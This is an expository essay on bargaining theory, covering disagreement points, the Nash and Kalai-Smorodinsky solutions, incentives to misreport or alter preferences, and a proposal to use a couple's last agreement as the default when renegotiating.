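# The disagreement point in repeated bargaining when preferences change

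## The bargaining problem and its disagreement point

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about people who could each gain from an agreement but want different agreements. Its modern form dates from 1950, when the mathematician John Nash modeled a negotiation using only what the parties can get by agreeing and what they get if they don't. Theorists call the second of these the disagreement point, or default. It matters even when the parties always reach a deal, because neither will accept less than they would get without one.

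In a one-off negotiation, the default if talks fail is usually clear. A customer who cannot agree on a price leaves the shop. The default is less clear when the same parties bargain repeatedly. Suppose two people agreed some years ago on how to divide an income, one of them has since come to want different things, and they are now bargaining again. If they fail to agree this time, the old division might stay in force, or it might lapse and leave each with whatever he or she would have alone, or one of them might be free to make the other miserable until they reach a deal. These defaults lead to different agreements. They also reward different conduct before the talks begin, including attempts to change what one wants or appears to want. One proposed rule keeps the last agreement in force until everybody accepts a new one, so that nobody gains by such attempts. Economists call this kind of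 default an endogenous status quo.

### What a bargaining problem consists of

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the party prefers. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, used a version that also covers gambles, in which the utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their utilities. The numbers therefore reflect the party's attitude to risk. If a party's utility from a share x of some good is √x, it is indifferent between getting a quarter of the good for sure and an even chance of getting all or none of it, since √(1/4) = 1/2. A party whose utility equals its share would be indifferent between that gamble and getting half for sure. The scale is arbitrary, because multiplying all of a party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change any of its choices.

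Each agreement gives party 1 a utility u₁ and party 2 a utility u₂, so it can be plotted as the point (u₁, u₂). The feasible set S contains all the points the parties can reach by agreeing, including by agreeing to toss a coin. The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) is the pair of utilities they get if they don't agree. An agreement is Pareto efficient if no feasible alternative is better for one party without being worse for the other. The surplus is the total gain available over d.

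Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates these parts with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must settle the tariff that the country will charge on imports from the Union during accession. If they fail, the existing tariff stays and the accession process ends. He also points out that an agreement needs the consent of both sides, while either side can bring about d by refusing.

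### Three solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement for a given feasible set and disagreement point. One can read it as a prediction of what rational bargainers will do, as Nash did, or as advice to an arbitrator.

The Nash solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash derived the rule of maximising the product of the parties' gains from four conditions: the agreement is efficient; the parties gain equally if the problem is symmetric; the choice of utility scale makes no difference; and the parties still pick the same agreement when options they did not pick disappear. Since scale makes no difference, we can set both defaults at zero and make (1, 1) the point with the largest product. No feasible point then has utilities that add up to more than 2, because the line from (1, 1) to such a point would include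 a point with a product larger than 1. So the feasible set fits inside a symmetric region whose edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that larger region, symmetry and efficiency require (1, 1), and removing the extra options leaves the choice unchanged.

The condition about disappearing options has been the controversial one. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to it in 1975 and asked instead that a party should never lose when the feasible set grows without raising the other party's best possible payoff. The Nash solution fails that test. To state their alternative, let a₁ be the highest utility party 1 could get from any agreement that leaves party 2 no worse off than the default, and define a₂ in the same way. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement at which

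(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂)

Each party thus gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had.

The egalitarian solution picks the highest feasible point at which the gains themselves are equal:

u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂

The egalitarian solution requires different people's utilities to be measured in comparable units, but the other two solutions do not. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a version of the tariff negotiation in which each side's utility rises linearly with its share. All three solutions then set the tariff at 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling the Union's utility numbers does not change what the Union would choose, but it moves the egalitarian tariff to 2/3 and leaves the other two at 1/2.

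### One example, with the default in three places

Two parties split a good of size 1. Party 1 receives x and has utility √x. Party 2 receives the rest and has utility 1 − x. If they fail to agree, neither receives anything, so the disagreement point is d = (0, 0).

The Nash solution maximises √x (1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − x = 2x, so party 1 gets 1/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. That maximum is 1 for each, so √x = 1 − x and party 1 gets about 0.382. The egalitarian solution gives the same split here because it also requires √x = 1 − x.

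Party 1 gets less than half either way because it dislikes risk and so is more worried than party 2 about ending with nothing. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981, as Kıbrıs reports, that this effect is general. Under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a party does better when its opponent becomes more averse to risk.

The next example changes only the default and keeps the good and both utility functions the same. If bargaining breaks down, one party gets a quarter of the good and the rest is wasted. The table gives party 1's share under each solution.

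| If the parties fail to agree | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has anything | 0.333 | 0.382 | 0.382 |
| Party 1 has a quarter | 0.589 | 0.594 | 0.677 |
| Party 2 has a quarter | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.250 |

Guaranteeing party 1 a quarter of the good raises its Nash share by about 0.26, whereas the same guarantee for party 2 lowers party 1's share by only about 0.08. Party 1 values the first portion of the good most, and once that portion is safe, party 1 has much less reason to give way. The choice of default matters more in this example than the choice among the three solutions, because the shares differ by less than 0.1 within any row and by more than 0.3 within every column.

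When each party's utility equals its share, the three solutions coincide. Each party gets its default plus half the surplus, so party 1's share is ½(1 + d₁ − d₂). A party's share therefore rises by half of any increase in its own default or decrease in the other party's.

### Candidates for the default

The oldest candidate for the disagreement point is the outcome in which the parties make no deal. Nash took as his default "the anticipation of no cooperation between the bargainers" and set its utility at zero for both. In his barter example, Bill and Jack each own several goods, and each keeps his own if they fail to agree. This is an outside default, meaning what the parties would have without any agreement. It suited Nash's case because he assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

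That assumption is often false, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. The default then becomes the result of whatever each side threatens to do if talks fail. An online essay by the pseudonymous Diffractor, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, describes a problem with this. If the parties will split the surplus equally afterwards, each side's best threat is the one that maximises its own utility minus the opponent's. Someone who acquires a way to do harm, at no cost to himself, that the victim would pay $1,000 to avoid can then demand $500 not to use it. This is the "half of the amount" rule from the last section, applied to the other party's default. So everyone has a reason to invent ways of hurting others, even though nobody ever carries them out.

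Diffractor's tentative remedy is a default of non-cooperative play, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the other is doing. If talks collapse, neither party wishes it had picked a different fallback. Diffractor concedes that many games have many such equilibria and offers no principled way to choose among them. One commenter replied that an agent free to choose its policy in advance might well commit to the harsh threat, because the commitment benefits it. The same commenter noted that an equilibrium default gives each party an extra incentive to change its preferences before bargaining, to shift the equilibrium in its favour, but did not think the point very strong, since the scheme gives no incentive for honest reports anyway. The point seems stronger than that when parties bargain repeatedly, since they have years between rounds to change their preferences.

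Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, also start from conflict, but they let its outcome depend on how much is still in dispute. Two siblings must divide an inheritance of ten euros. A court fight would waste seven and leave the stronger sibling with two and the weaker with one. If that outcome is a fixed default, both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions split the other seven euros equally, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5. But once the siblings have granted each other two and one, a fight would be over only the remaining seven euros, and would again favour the stronger sibling two to one. So they grant each other two and one again, and continue until nothing is left to fight over, ending with 20/3 and 10/3. The stronger sibling's advantage in court then affects the division of all ten euros, rather than only the three that would survive a fight.

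The remaining candidate is the last agreement. Its practical advantage over conflict defaults is that both parties can observe an agreement already in force, whereas a fight they avoid leaves no evidence of how it would have ended. In the √x example, suppose the parties split the good equally when party 1's utility was still equal to its share, and party 1 then became more cautious. With no deal as the default, the Nash solution cuts party 1's share from 1/2 to 1/3. With the old split as the default, the share stays at 1/2 because neither party can have more unless the other has less. This default would preserve a bad bargain in the same way.

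### A status quo and a threat

Writers on bargaining often conflate the status quo with a threat. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls the disagreement point the utility of the "status quo", meaning the parties' payoff in the absence of any agreement. Other writers call the same term in the formula the "threat point". But a status quo continues if nobody acts, whereas somebody would have to carry out a threat after the talks had failed, possibly to their own detriment and with nothing left to gain.

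In a wage negotiation, the present wage is the status quo and a strike is the threat, and the union may well consider both when it bargains. In *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977) built a model on this separation. They dropped Nash's symmetry condition and let the final allocation depend on both the status quo and the threat point. They obtained a class of solutions instead of a single formula, but showed that repeated play converges to the Nash allocation under certain conditions.

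Repetition also makes threats easier to believe. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) gave firmer foundations to Nash's two-stage game of 1953 and applied the same reasoning to repeated games with contracts. They found that enforcing threats was much less of a problem in these games than in Nash's one-shot setting. This makes it harder to use the last agreement as the default. Even if a rule keeps the old terms in force, a party may still be able to strike or work slowly, in which case the utilities that follow a breakdown are no longer those of the old agreement. The last agreement is the disagreement point in the full sense only if something holds both parties to it while they negotiate.

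### How far bargainers respond to the default

All of this assumes that disagreement payoffs affect real agreements about as much as the formulas predict. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) tested this in the laboratory in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* Subjects divided a sum of money with changing opponents. In every round, the experimenters drew each party's disagreement payoff at random from between 5% and 45% of the sum, and both parties knew both payoffs. Some subjects made one demand each, simultaneously, and received it only if the two demands were compatible. Others bargained freely. Theory predicts that, if parties care only about their own expected money, an extra pound in one party's disagreement payoff adds 50 pence to what that party gets in an agreement, and an extra pound in the opponent's takes 50 pence away.

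With simultaneous demands, an extra pound in a subject's own default payoff gained them about 20 pence, and an extra pound in their opponent's lost them slightly less. In free bargaining, both effects were about 30 pence. Overall, subjects responded about half as strongly as predicted, in both early and late rounds. Risk aversion does not explain the weak response, because the standard models that allow for it predict a stronger one. A simple model in which people also care about the other party's payoff explains the results better.

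Perhaps subjects ignored their disagreement payoffs because they had done nothing to earn them. In a later experiment with 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen, reported in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had subjects earn theirs. Subjects spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15 pence to their disagreement payoff in a negotiation over £10. Some had longer strings, so the disagreement payoffs came out unequal. In about a quarter of cases, one party had earned more than £5 and would have received less from an equal split than from disagreeing. For example, if the disagreement payoffs are £6 and £1, the predicted division is £7.50 and £2.50.

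Subjects still responded less than predicted in most conditions, and least when they made simultaneous demands and neither would lose money by splitting equally. The response came close to the prediction only when they could bargain freely and one party had earned more than half the sum. The habit of splitting equally seems to limit the influence of the disagreement point unless an equal split would cost somebody money. The shortfall also varies between experiments. Anbarci and Feltovich calculate responses of about 71% and 78% of the predicted size from the data of Fischer, Güth and Pull (2007), whose subjects each named an ambitious demand and a fallback demand.

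If people respond to defaults half as strongly as the formulas predict, they also gain only about half as much by shifting them, so manipulation is correspondingly less of a danger. It is hard to say how far this applies when the default is a previous agreement. The defaults in the two Anbarci and Feltovich experiments were sums of money, drawn at random or earned at a keyboard, not terms that the same two people had once accepted. Bargainers might well find an old agreement as natural a place to settle as an equal split.

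### Misreporting, altering and drift

A bargaining solution needs each party's utility function, and the function supplied can differ from the previous round's for different reasons. Party 1, whose utility is √x, has a Nash share of 1/3. It could obtain 1/2 by falsely claiming that its utility is x. It could also change its actual utility to something close to x by building up savings before the talks, with the talks in mind, until it no longer feared losing the good. Or it could inherit the same savings, with the same effect on its utility. This last case is preference drift, a change between rounds that nobody made in order to gain from bargaining.

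The Nash solution gives the same split whether a party misreports its preferences, deliberately alters them, or has them drift, because the utility function it receives is the same in all three cases. Nash ruled out misreporting by assuming that each party fully knows the other's preferences, but this does not stop a party from altering its own. The better the other side knows a party's preferences, the more reliably altering them improves that party's share. An audit would not help either, since honest reports of altered and drifted preferences can be identical even though the motives differ. A rule that uses only utility functions therefore cannot refuse to reward alteration while still adjusting to drift.

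## Two people dividing goods according to the preferences they report

Suppose an arbitrator applies the Nash solution to the utility functions that the parties report in the √x example, where neither party gets anything if they fail to agree. If party 1 reports a utility of x instead of √x, the arbitrator maximises x(1 − x) and gives party 1 a share of 1/2 rather than 1/3, so party 2 loses a sixth of the good. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the same lie raises party 1's share from about 0.382 to 1/2.

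### Why it pays to appear less risk-averse

The lie works because it hides how much party 1 fears a breakdown. Imagine that a party has an offer of x and can hold out for slightly more, x + h, at a probability p that the talks collapse and it gets nothing. Holding out is worthwhile if (1 − p) u(x + h) is greater than u(x). For small h, the largest risk the party would accept is about

h × u′(x) / u(x)

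where u′(x) is the slope of its utility function at x. The Nash solution picks the split at which both parties would accept the same risk for the same small addition. At an equal split, party 1 would accept a 1% risk of losing everything for another hundredth of the good, while party 2 would accept 2%. So party 1 has to give way until its share is down to 1/3, where both would accept 1.5%. By reporting a utility of x, party 1 claims to be willing to run twice the risk that it really would.

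There is a limit to how bold a party can appear if the arbitrator accepts only concave utility functions, in which each extra bit of the good adds no more utility than the bit before. People who don't enjoy gambling have such functions. If u is concave and u(0) = 0, then u(x) is at least x × u′(x), so u′(x)/u(x) is never more than 1/x. A linear utility function reaches that limit at every split, so reporting one makes a party look as bold as the arbitrator allows. It is the best report whatever the other party says, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. Crawford and Varian (1979) established this result for one good in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*. If both parties report linear utility functions, they split the good equally.

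Kannai (1977), in *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions*, had found a similar result for several goods. If the parties' ordinal preferences are public knowledge, it is again a dominant strategy for each party to report the least concave utility function that fits its preferences. A party's ordinal preferences are its ranking of the possible bundles of goods, without any information about its attitude to gambles. Many concave utility functions fit the same ranking, and all the others can be made from the least concave one by adding curvature. With one good, the least concave function is linear.

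Kıbrıs, in his survey of bargaining theory, describes the one-good case as a game in which each side can report either a linear or a square-root utility. If both report the same utility, each gets half. If the reports differ, the side that reports linear utility gets 2/3. So two people who are equally averse to risk gain nothing by both lying, because they would have split the good equally anyway. In the example above, party 2's true utility is already linear, so party 2 can't respond to party 1 by reporting less aversion to risk.

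That asymmetry comes from allowing only concave reports. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, saw no reason to restrict lies in this way and let the parties also claim to enjoy gambling. If their reports imply that some gamble would suit both better than the available splits, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Suppose party 1 honestly reports √x, where x is party 1's share, and party 2 reports 1 − √x. The two reported utilities always add up to 1, and the Nash solution gives each party a reported utility of 1/2. Since √x = 1/2 when x = 1/4, party 1 gets only a quarter.

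With these wider reports, the parties no longer have a dominant strategy, and there are many Nash equilibria, which are pairs of reports where neither party can gain by changing only its own. Gómez proved that an efficient split can be an equilibrium outcome exactly when both parties truly like it at least as much as the coin toss. In this example, that includes every share for party 1 from 1/4 to 1/2, and a party that can commit to its report first can choose among them. The equal split is the best of these for party 1, so a rule against claiming to enjoy risk favours the party that is truly more risk-averse.

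### Several goods and private tastes

When there are several goods and neither party knows the other's tastes, they can also lie about which goods they like. No report is then best against every report the other might make, so theorists look for equilibria. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two people who divide any number of goods. Each reports a utility function, which must be concave and increase with the amount of each good, and a rule for breaking ties. He found that certain market allocations are equilibrium outcomes under a class of solutions that includes both Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In these allocations, both parties have the same income and buy goods at prices that make demand equal supply, and the only restriction is that neither may ask for more of a good than exists.

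Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended the result to any number of people, each of whom starts with some of every good and keeps this endowment if the talks fail. He assumed only that the bargaining solution is efficient according to the reports and never leaves anyone worse off than the default according to that person's own report. Every market allocation that people could reach by trading from their endowments is then an equilibrium outcome. The reports that produce it are linear, with the market prices as the weights on the goods.

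To illustrate the proof, suppose two people each own half a kilo of tea and half a kilo of coffee. Party 1 prefers tea and has utility t^(3/4) c^(1/4), while party 2 prefers coffee and has utility t^(1/4) c^(3/4). In a market, tea and coffee would have the same price, and party 1 would end up with 0.75 kg of tea and 0.25 kg of coffee. The Nash solution gives the same allocation if both report honestly, because the example is symmetric.

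Suppose both parties claim to find tea and coffee interchangeable, and report a utility of t + c. Each already has a kilo in total, so according to these reports nobody can gain from trade, but swapping tea for coffee one for one doesn't hurt anybody. The market allocation is therefore one of many that tie, and both parties can name it as their tie-breaker. Neither can then do better with a different lie. If party 1 changes its report, the solution still cannot leave party 2 with less than a kilo in total, because by its report, party 2 would then be worse off than at the default. So party 1 can have at most a kilo, and the market allocation already gives it the kilo it likes best, 0.75 kg of tea and 0.25 kg of coffee. The same argument applies to party 2.

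Under the Nash solution, party 1 gets 0.765 kg of tea and 0.296 kg of coffee if it falsely claims that the two are interchangeable and party 2 reports honestly. This is more of both goods than party 1 gets when both parties are honest. If party 2 makes the same claim, that gain disappears.

Kıbrıs also proved a converse, that every equilibrium with linear reports gives a market allocation. For more than two people, he had to assume what he calls interiority, meaning that everyone prefers any bundle with some of every good to any bundle that lacks at least one good. An arbitrator could then secure a market allocation by accepting only linear reports. Without such a restriction, other equilibria may exist, and Gómez notes that Sobel had already found a fairly ordinary example with non-linear reports. Sobel later studied a different rule, which adds up everyone's utilities after putting them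 on a common scale. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (1998), he gave conditions under which the market allocations are the only equilibrium outcomes in which nobody randomises.

So two people can both lie about their preferences without the division turning out badly for them. But the theorems only identify reports that neither person would want to change. They don't explain how two people who don't know each other's preferences would both arrive at the market prices, which depend on both people's preferences.

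Lying can also do much more damage when the parties are bargaining over a public good, meaning something both will use once it exists. Suppose two neighbours are deciding how much to spend on a shared path, and each euro spent is worth 70 cents to each of them. Both would benefit from building the path if they split the cost. But if each claims that a euro spent is worth only 10 cents to him, nothing gets built, and neither can gain by changing only his own report. Given his report, the other neighbour will pay at most 10 cents of each euro, which leaves 90 cents to pay for a benefit of 70. Kıbrıs found that interiority rules out such equilibria with linear reports, because under interiority everyone wants at least a little of the public good at any price. Without interiority, these equilibria can occur even with two people.

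### A liar with an honest partner

In these equilibria, both parties lie. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, asked in a series of online essays what happens when only one does. In the first, *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, he proved that any rule that is efficient and treats the parties symmetrically will sometimes reward a liar. The proof uses two situations that a lie can make look identical.

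In one situation, the possible outcomes have utilities (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.95, 0.95), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.55), with party 1's utility first. An efficient and symmetric rule has to pick (0.95, 0.95). Party 2 now claims that this outcome is worth only 0.4 to it. The efficient agreements, according to the reports, then lie on two lines, the first from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.4) and the second from (0.95, 0.4) to (1, 0). Every point on the first line except (0.95, 0.4) is a gamble that is really worth more than 0.95 to party 2. Party 2 therefore gains from the lie unless the rule picks a point on the second line.

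But the same reports can come from a situation in which the true outcomes are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Here party 1 lies by claiming that the last two are worth 0.6 and 0.95 to it. If the rule picks an outcome on the line to (1, 0), party 1 really gets at least 0.6, whereas it would have got 0.55 by being honest. The rule depends only on the reports, so it must reward the liar in one situation or the other.

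This leaves open how much a liar can gain. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argued that the answer is about as bad as it could be. If a liar knows an honest partner's utility function, he can obtain any outcome that both prefer to the default. The construction goes as follows:

1. The liar lists the outcomes that both parties really prefer to the default and picks his favourite, O. It will usually be one that the partner only just prefers to no deal.
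2. He reports that every other outcome on the list is worse for him than no deal. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions never give a party less than its default, so none of these can now be the agreement.
3. He makes sure that no gamble involving them is attractive either. Under the Nash solution, he may have to report utilities for them that are far below the default.
4. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, he also adjusts his reported utility for O so that it looks like an equal fraction of each side's largest possible gain. Armstrong measures that gain over all outcomes, including those the partner would refuse. The liar can therefore keep his own maximum where it was by claiming to love something that the partner hates.

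In the √x example, party 1 could choose the split that gives it 99% of the good as O. On a scale where no deal is 0 and O is 1, it would have to report a utility of −48 or less for an equal split and −98 or less for the split that gives party 2 everything. Otherwise the Nash solution would be a lottery between O and one of those splits. Party 2, which has linear utility and reports it honestly, ends up with 1% of the good.

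In *Lying in negotiations: a maximally bad problem*, Armstrong generalised the argument to all bargaining solutions. If a solution would produce some outcome for a partner with a particular utility function, the liar can get that outcome by claiming to have that function. Agreeing on a solution therefore only determines which outcomes the liar can choose from.

If a coin toss gives one party the right to decide everything, neither party gains by misreporting their preferences, but they lose much of the benefit of bargaining. In the √x example, a coin toss for the whole good gives each an expected utility of 1/2, whereas the Nash split based on honest reports gives party 1 about 0.58 and party 2 about 0.67. Armstrong suspected, but did not prove, that only variants of this coin toss remove the incentive to lie.

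If both parties use his construction, they will usually end up at the default. Each rejects everything except its own favourite outcome, so they claim to want the same agreement only if one outcome is best for both. One commenter compared lying about preferences to cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat.

Another commenter on *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* asked where the liar's knowledge would come from. If everyone knows everyone's preferences, nobody will believe a false report, and if nobody knows anything, the liar can't tell which outcomes his partner would accept. Armstrong replied that the worrying case is when one party knows much more than the other. This seems right for a single deal between strangers. But a couple or two business partners will often know each other about equally well, and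 neither would believe the other's claim that 98% of the good is worse than nothing.

Armstrong suggested four remedies, and thought none of them fully satisfactory:

- The parties can use a rule that is hard to exploit and accept smaller gains from trade. A shop that sets a price and leaves the customer to take it or not is doing something similar.
- They can find out each other's true preferences from past behaviour and other evidence, and refuse to deal with anyone who makes that difficult.
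- They can hide their own preferences, so that a liar doesn't know which outcomes they would accept.
- They can deal with many partners at once, since it is harder to invent one false utility function that exploits them all.

He added that people who bargain repeatedly can punish a partner they catch lying, for instance by trusting him less. The last two remedies are of little use to two people who already know each other well and have only each other to bargain with. The second remedy is more promising for them, but it cannot stop people from really changing their preferences to match the lie, which one commenter thought could be worth doing to get the better deal.

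### Why the two results differ

Sobel and Kıbrıs let people misreport their preferences but require reported utility to increase with the amount of each good, so nobody can claim to value 99% of a good highly and 98% of it less than nothing. With the Nash solution, this restriction alone protects an honest party. Suppose two people are dividing goods and get nothing if they fail to agree. Put both reported utilities on a scale where nothing is 0 and all the goods together are 1. The Nash solution then gives each party at least 1/2 on its own reported scale. Sobel found this result first, and Gómez shows it by following a proof by Hervé Moulin.

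If the Nash agreement is (v, w), the line that separates the feasible set from all the pairs with a larger product runs through (2v, 0) and (0, 2w). Giving party 1 everything is feasible and produces the pair (1, 0), so that pair can't lie beyond the line. This means 2v is at least 1, so v is at least 1/2. By the same argument, w is also at least 1/2.

In the √x example, an honest party 2 is therefore sure of half the good as long as party 1 must report an increasing utility function. Armstrong's liar gets around this by claiming that he would rather have no deal than see party 2 get everything. His reported utility for that outcome is then far below zero, so the proof no longer holds.

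Which assumption is more realistic depends on what the parties are bargaining about. If they are dividing money, hardly anyone would believe a person who claimed to prefer getting nothing to getting 98% of it. But people do strongly object to particular towns, jobs or religious schools, and a false objection of that kind is much harder to expose.

The other difference is that in Armstrong the partner reports honestly, while in Sobel and in Kıbrıs the partner has chosen a report that is a good reply to the liar's. In both cases, a liar can only obtain outcomes that the partner claims to like at least as much as the default. When party 2 truthfully reports its taste for coffee, some of these outcomes are better for party 1 than the market allocation, but when party 2 claims that tea and coffee are interchangeable, none is better for party 1 than what it could have bought in the market.

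### How much room the default leaves

Since an honest party never agrees to anything worse than its default, the most a liar can take depends on the default. In the tea and coffee example, where each party keeps half of both goods if they fail to agree, even the lie in Armstrong's construction could get party 1 no more than about 0.805 kg of tea and 0.315 kg of coffee. If failing to agree left both parties with nothing, the same lie could get party 1 nearly all of both goods.

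The next table is for the single good again. It shows party 1's Nash share if party 1 reports honestly, its share if it reports a linear utility, and the limit on what it could get by Armstrong's method. Party 2 reports honestly in all three cases.

| If the parties fail to agree | Honest report | Linear report | Limit under Armstrong's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has anything | 0.333 | 0.500 | 1 |
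| Party 1 has a quarter, the rest is wasted | 0.589 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Party 2 has a quarter, the rest is wasted | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Each has a half | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Giving party 2 a quarter lowers the limit, because party 2 can then fall back on that quarter if bargaining breaks down. Giving the quarter to party 1 instead doesn't change the limit, but it reduces party 1's gain from reporting linear preferences from 0.167 to 0.036, because party 1 fears a breakdown less and so has less fear to hide. When each party already has half, no other split is better for both, so lying gains nothing.

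The protection works only if the liar can't change the default. Armstrong points out that if the parties calculate the default from the utilities they report, a liar can manipulate the default too. Kıbrıs raises a similar problem with endowments, since people could lie about what they own if others can't observe it. The protection also requires a solution that never leaves a party below its default. Armstrong had proposed one that sometimes does so for the sake of larger gains overall, and he concedes that it gives a liar even more outcomes to choose from.

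If the default were fixed, visible to both parties and already efficient, neither could gain by lying about their preferences. An outside default is rarely efficient, because people usually bargain to improve on it, but an agreement they have already reached may well be efficient.

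## A couple that renegotiates when preferences change

Married couples bargain for decades about money, housework, children and where to live, and most people's preferences change in that time. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, who does mathematical research on artificial intelligence, published a draft of her marriage vows online and asked readers to look for mistakes. Under these vows, the couple settle everything by a bargaining solution. During the discussion, she described an amendment that makes their existing agreement the default whenever their preferences change.

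### What the vows require

Under the Vow of Honesty, neither spouse may intentionally deceive the other without the other's consent, or withhold information that the other would want in hindsight. The Vow of Concord commits both to the policy that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution picks, given their beliefs and utility functions, with never having married as the disagreement point. The final version uses the Nash solution instead, for a reason related to bargaining in stages. Under the Vow of Good Faith, the couple settle disputes about what the vows mean by choosing the reading they would have agreed on at their wedding if they had known what they know now.

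The couple choose a policy, which is a plan for every situation that might arise, before they know which one will. Suppose marriage is worth 1 to each spouse, compared with not marrying, if they stay in their home town. One of them will get a job offer abroad, and each is equally likely to get it. If they move, marriage is worth 4 to the spouse with the offer and −1 to the other. A plan to move for whoever gets the offer has an expected value of ½ × 4 + ½ × (−1) = 1.5 for each spouse, so they would choose it over staying under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. When the offer comes, the spouse without it will wish they had never married, but the vow still requires them to move. Divorce laws differ on whether that spouse should be free to leave.

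The default also stays fixed at what each spouse expected from not marrying, rather than changing to what each would have after a divorce. A spouse who breaks the vow must return to the agreed policy as soon as possible, and bears the loss if the breach has made the old plan impossible.

Some readers doubted that people know their own utility functions well enough to keep such a vow. Kosoy answered that asking a person to choose between enough pairs of lotteries would, in principle, reveal their utility function. Another reader suggested that the spouses could simply promise to give real weight to each other's interests, and she replied that the formula specifies how much weight.

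### The amendment

One reader objected that both spouses would be different people in ten years. The original vow leaves the couple two unattractive ways to handle this. They could keep to the policy that suited them on their wedding day, even if neither still wants it. Or they could apply the solution to their new utility functions, with not marrying still as the default, but this would give each spouse a reason to change their own preferences.

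If the good in the √x example is extra income that neither spouse would have without the marriage, the cautious spouse could gain by building up savings before the next round. This doesn't break the Vow of Honesty, because the new preferences are real.

Under Kosoy's amendment, the couple bargain again when their utility functions change, and the disagreement point is the policy they agreed on last time. She wrote that this choice "avoids perverse incentives to change your own utility function". Each spouse judges that policy by their current preferences, so their utilities at the disagreement point can change even though the policy stays the same.

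### Why changing one's own preferences gains nothing

Kosoy did not prove her claim. The proof below and the worked examples after it are not hers and do not come from any published source.

Let x be the agreement in force, and suppose it is efficient given party 1's utility function u₁ and party 2's utility function u₂. Party 2 still has u₂ and reports it honestly. Party 1 now reports a different function, either falsely or because its preferences have changed, and the parties reach a new agreement y.

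1. The solution never leaves a party worse off than the default, so u₂(y) ≥ u₂(x).
2. If party 1 gained from the change, so that u₁(y) > u₁(x), then y would be better than x for party 1 and no worse for party 2.
3. There is no such agreement, because x is efficient. So u₁(y) ≤ u₁(x).

The proof works for any solution that never leaves a party below the default, including all three described earlier. It also works for more than two parties, as long as all the others are unchanged and honest. It requires little knowledge of utility functions, because party 2 only has to recognise and refuse proposals that are worse for it than the present arrangement. The readers' doubt that people know their own utility functions is therefore a reasonable objection to how the couple would find the Kalai-Smorodinsky policy, but a much weaker objection to the amendment.

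In the √x example, suppose the parties agreed on the Nash split when both were honest, so party 1 has 1/3 and party 2 has 2/3. If party 1 now claims its utility is x, party 2 still refuses anything below 2/3, and party 1 stays at 1/3. Party 1 can't get more than this even by using Armstrong's method of lying.

Some lies make the liar worse off. Suppose party 1 claims to enjoy gambling and reports a utility of x². Under that report, its old share of 1/3 is worth only 1/9, and both parties would gain from a lottery for the whole good. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give party 1 a 2/9 chance of winning, which lowers its true expected utility from about 0.58 to 0.22. If party 1 returns to honest reports before the lottery is held, the lottery is now the default, and party 1 gets a guaranteed share of only about 0.13.

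Party 1 also cannot gain by a series of changes. Call the successive agreements x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, with each one serving as the default for the next. Party 2 never accepts less than it already has, so every agreement in the series is at least as good for party 2 as x₀, and the proof applies to each. Party 1 therefore cannot gain by changing its preferences for the negotiation and changing them back afterwards. If the default were no deal, party 1 could gain this way. It could become bold, obtain half of the good, and then become cautious again and enjoy the half.

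### Judging a change by the old preferences

The proof measures party 1's gain by the preferences it had before the change. This is the right test of an incentive because someone deciding whether to change has only their present preferences to decide by. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) state the same test for artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's). They hold that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off as judged by its current utility function.

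Miller and colleagues point out that other agents may respond to an AI's utility function itself, not only to its behaviour. Changing its preferences may therefore serve the AI's old preferences better than keeping them and just behaving as the new ones would dictate. They expect such changes mainly when an AI cares how others will treat it and those others can observe its utility function at least in part. Spouses usually meet both conditions. But if the default is an efficient agreement, party 2's response can no longer make the change worthwhile, because party 2 won't give up anything it already has.

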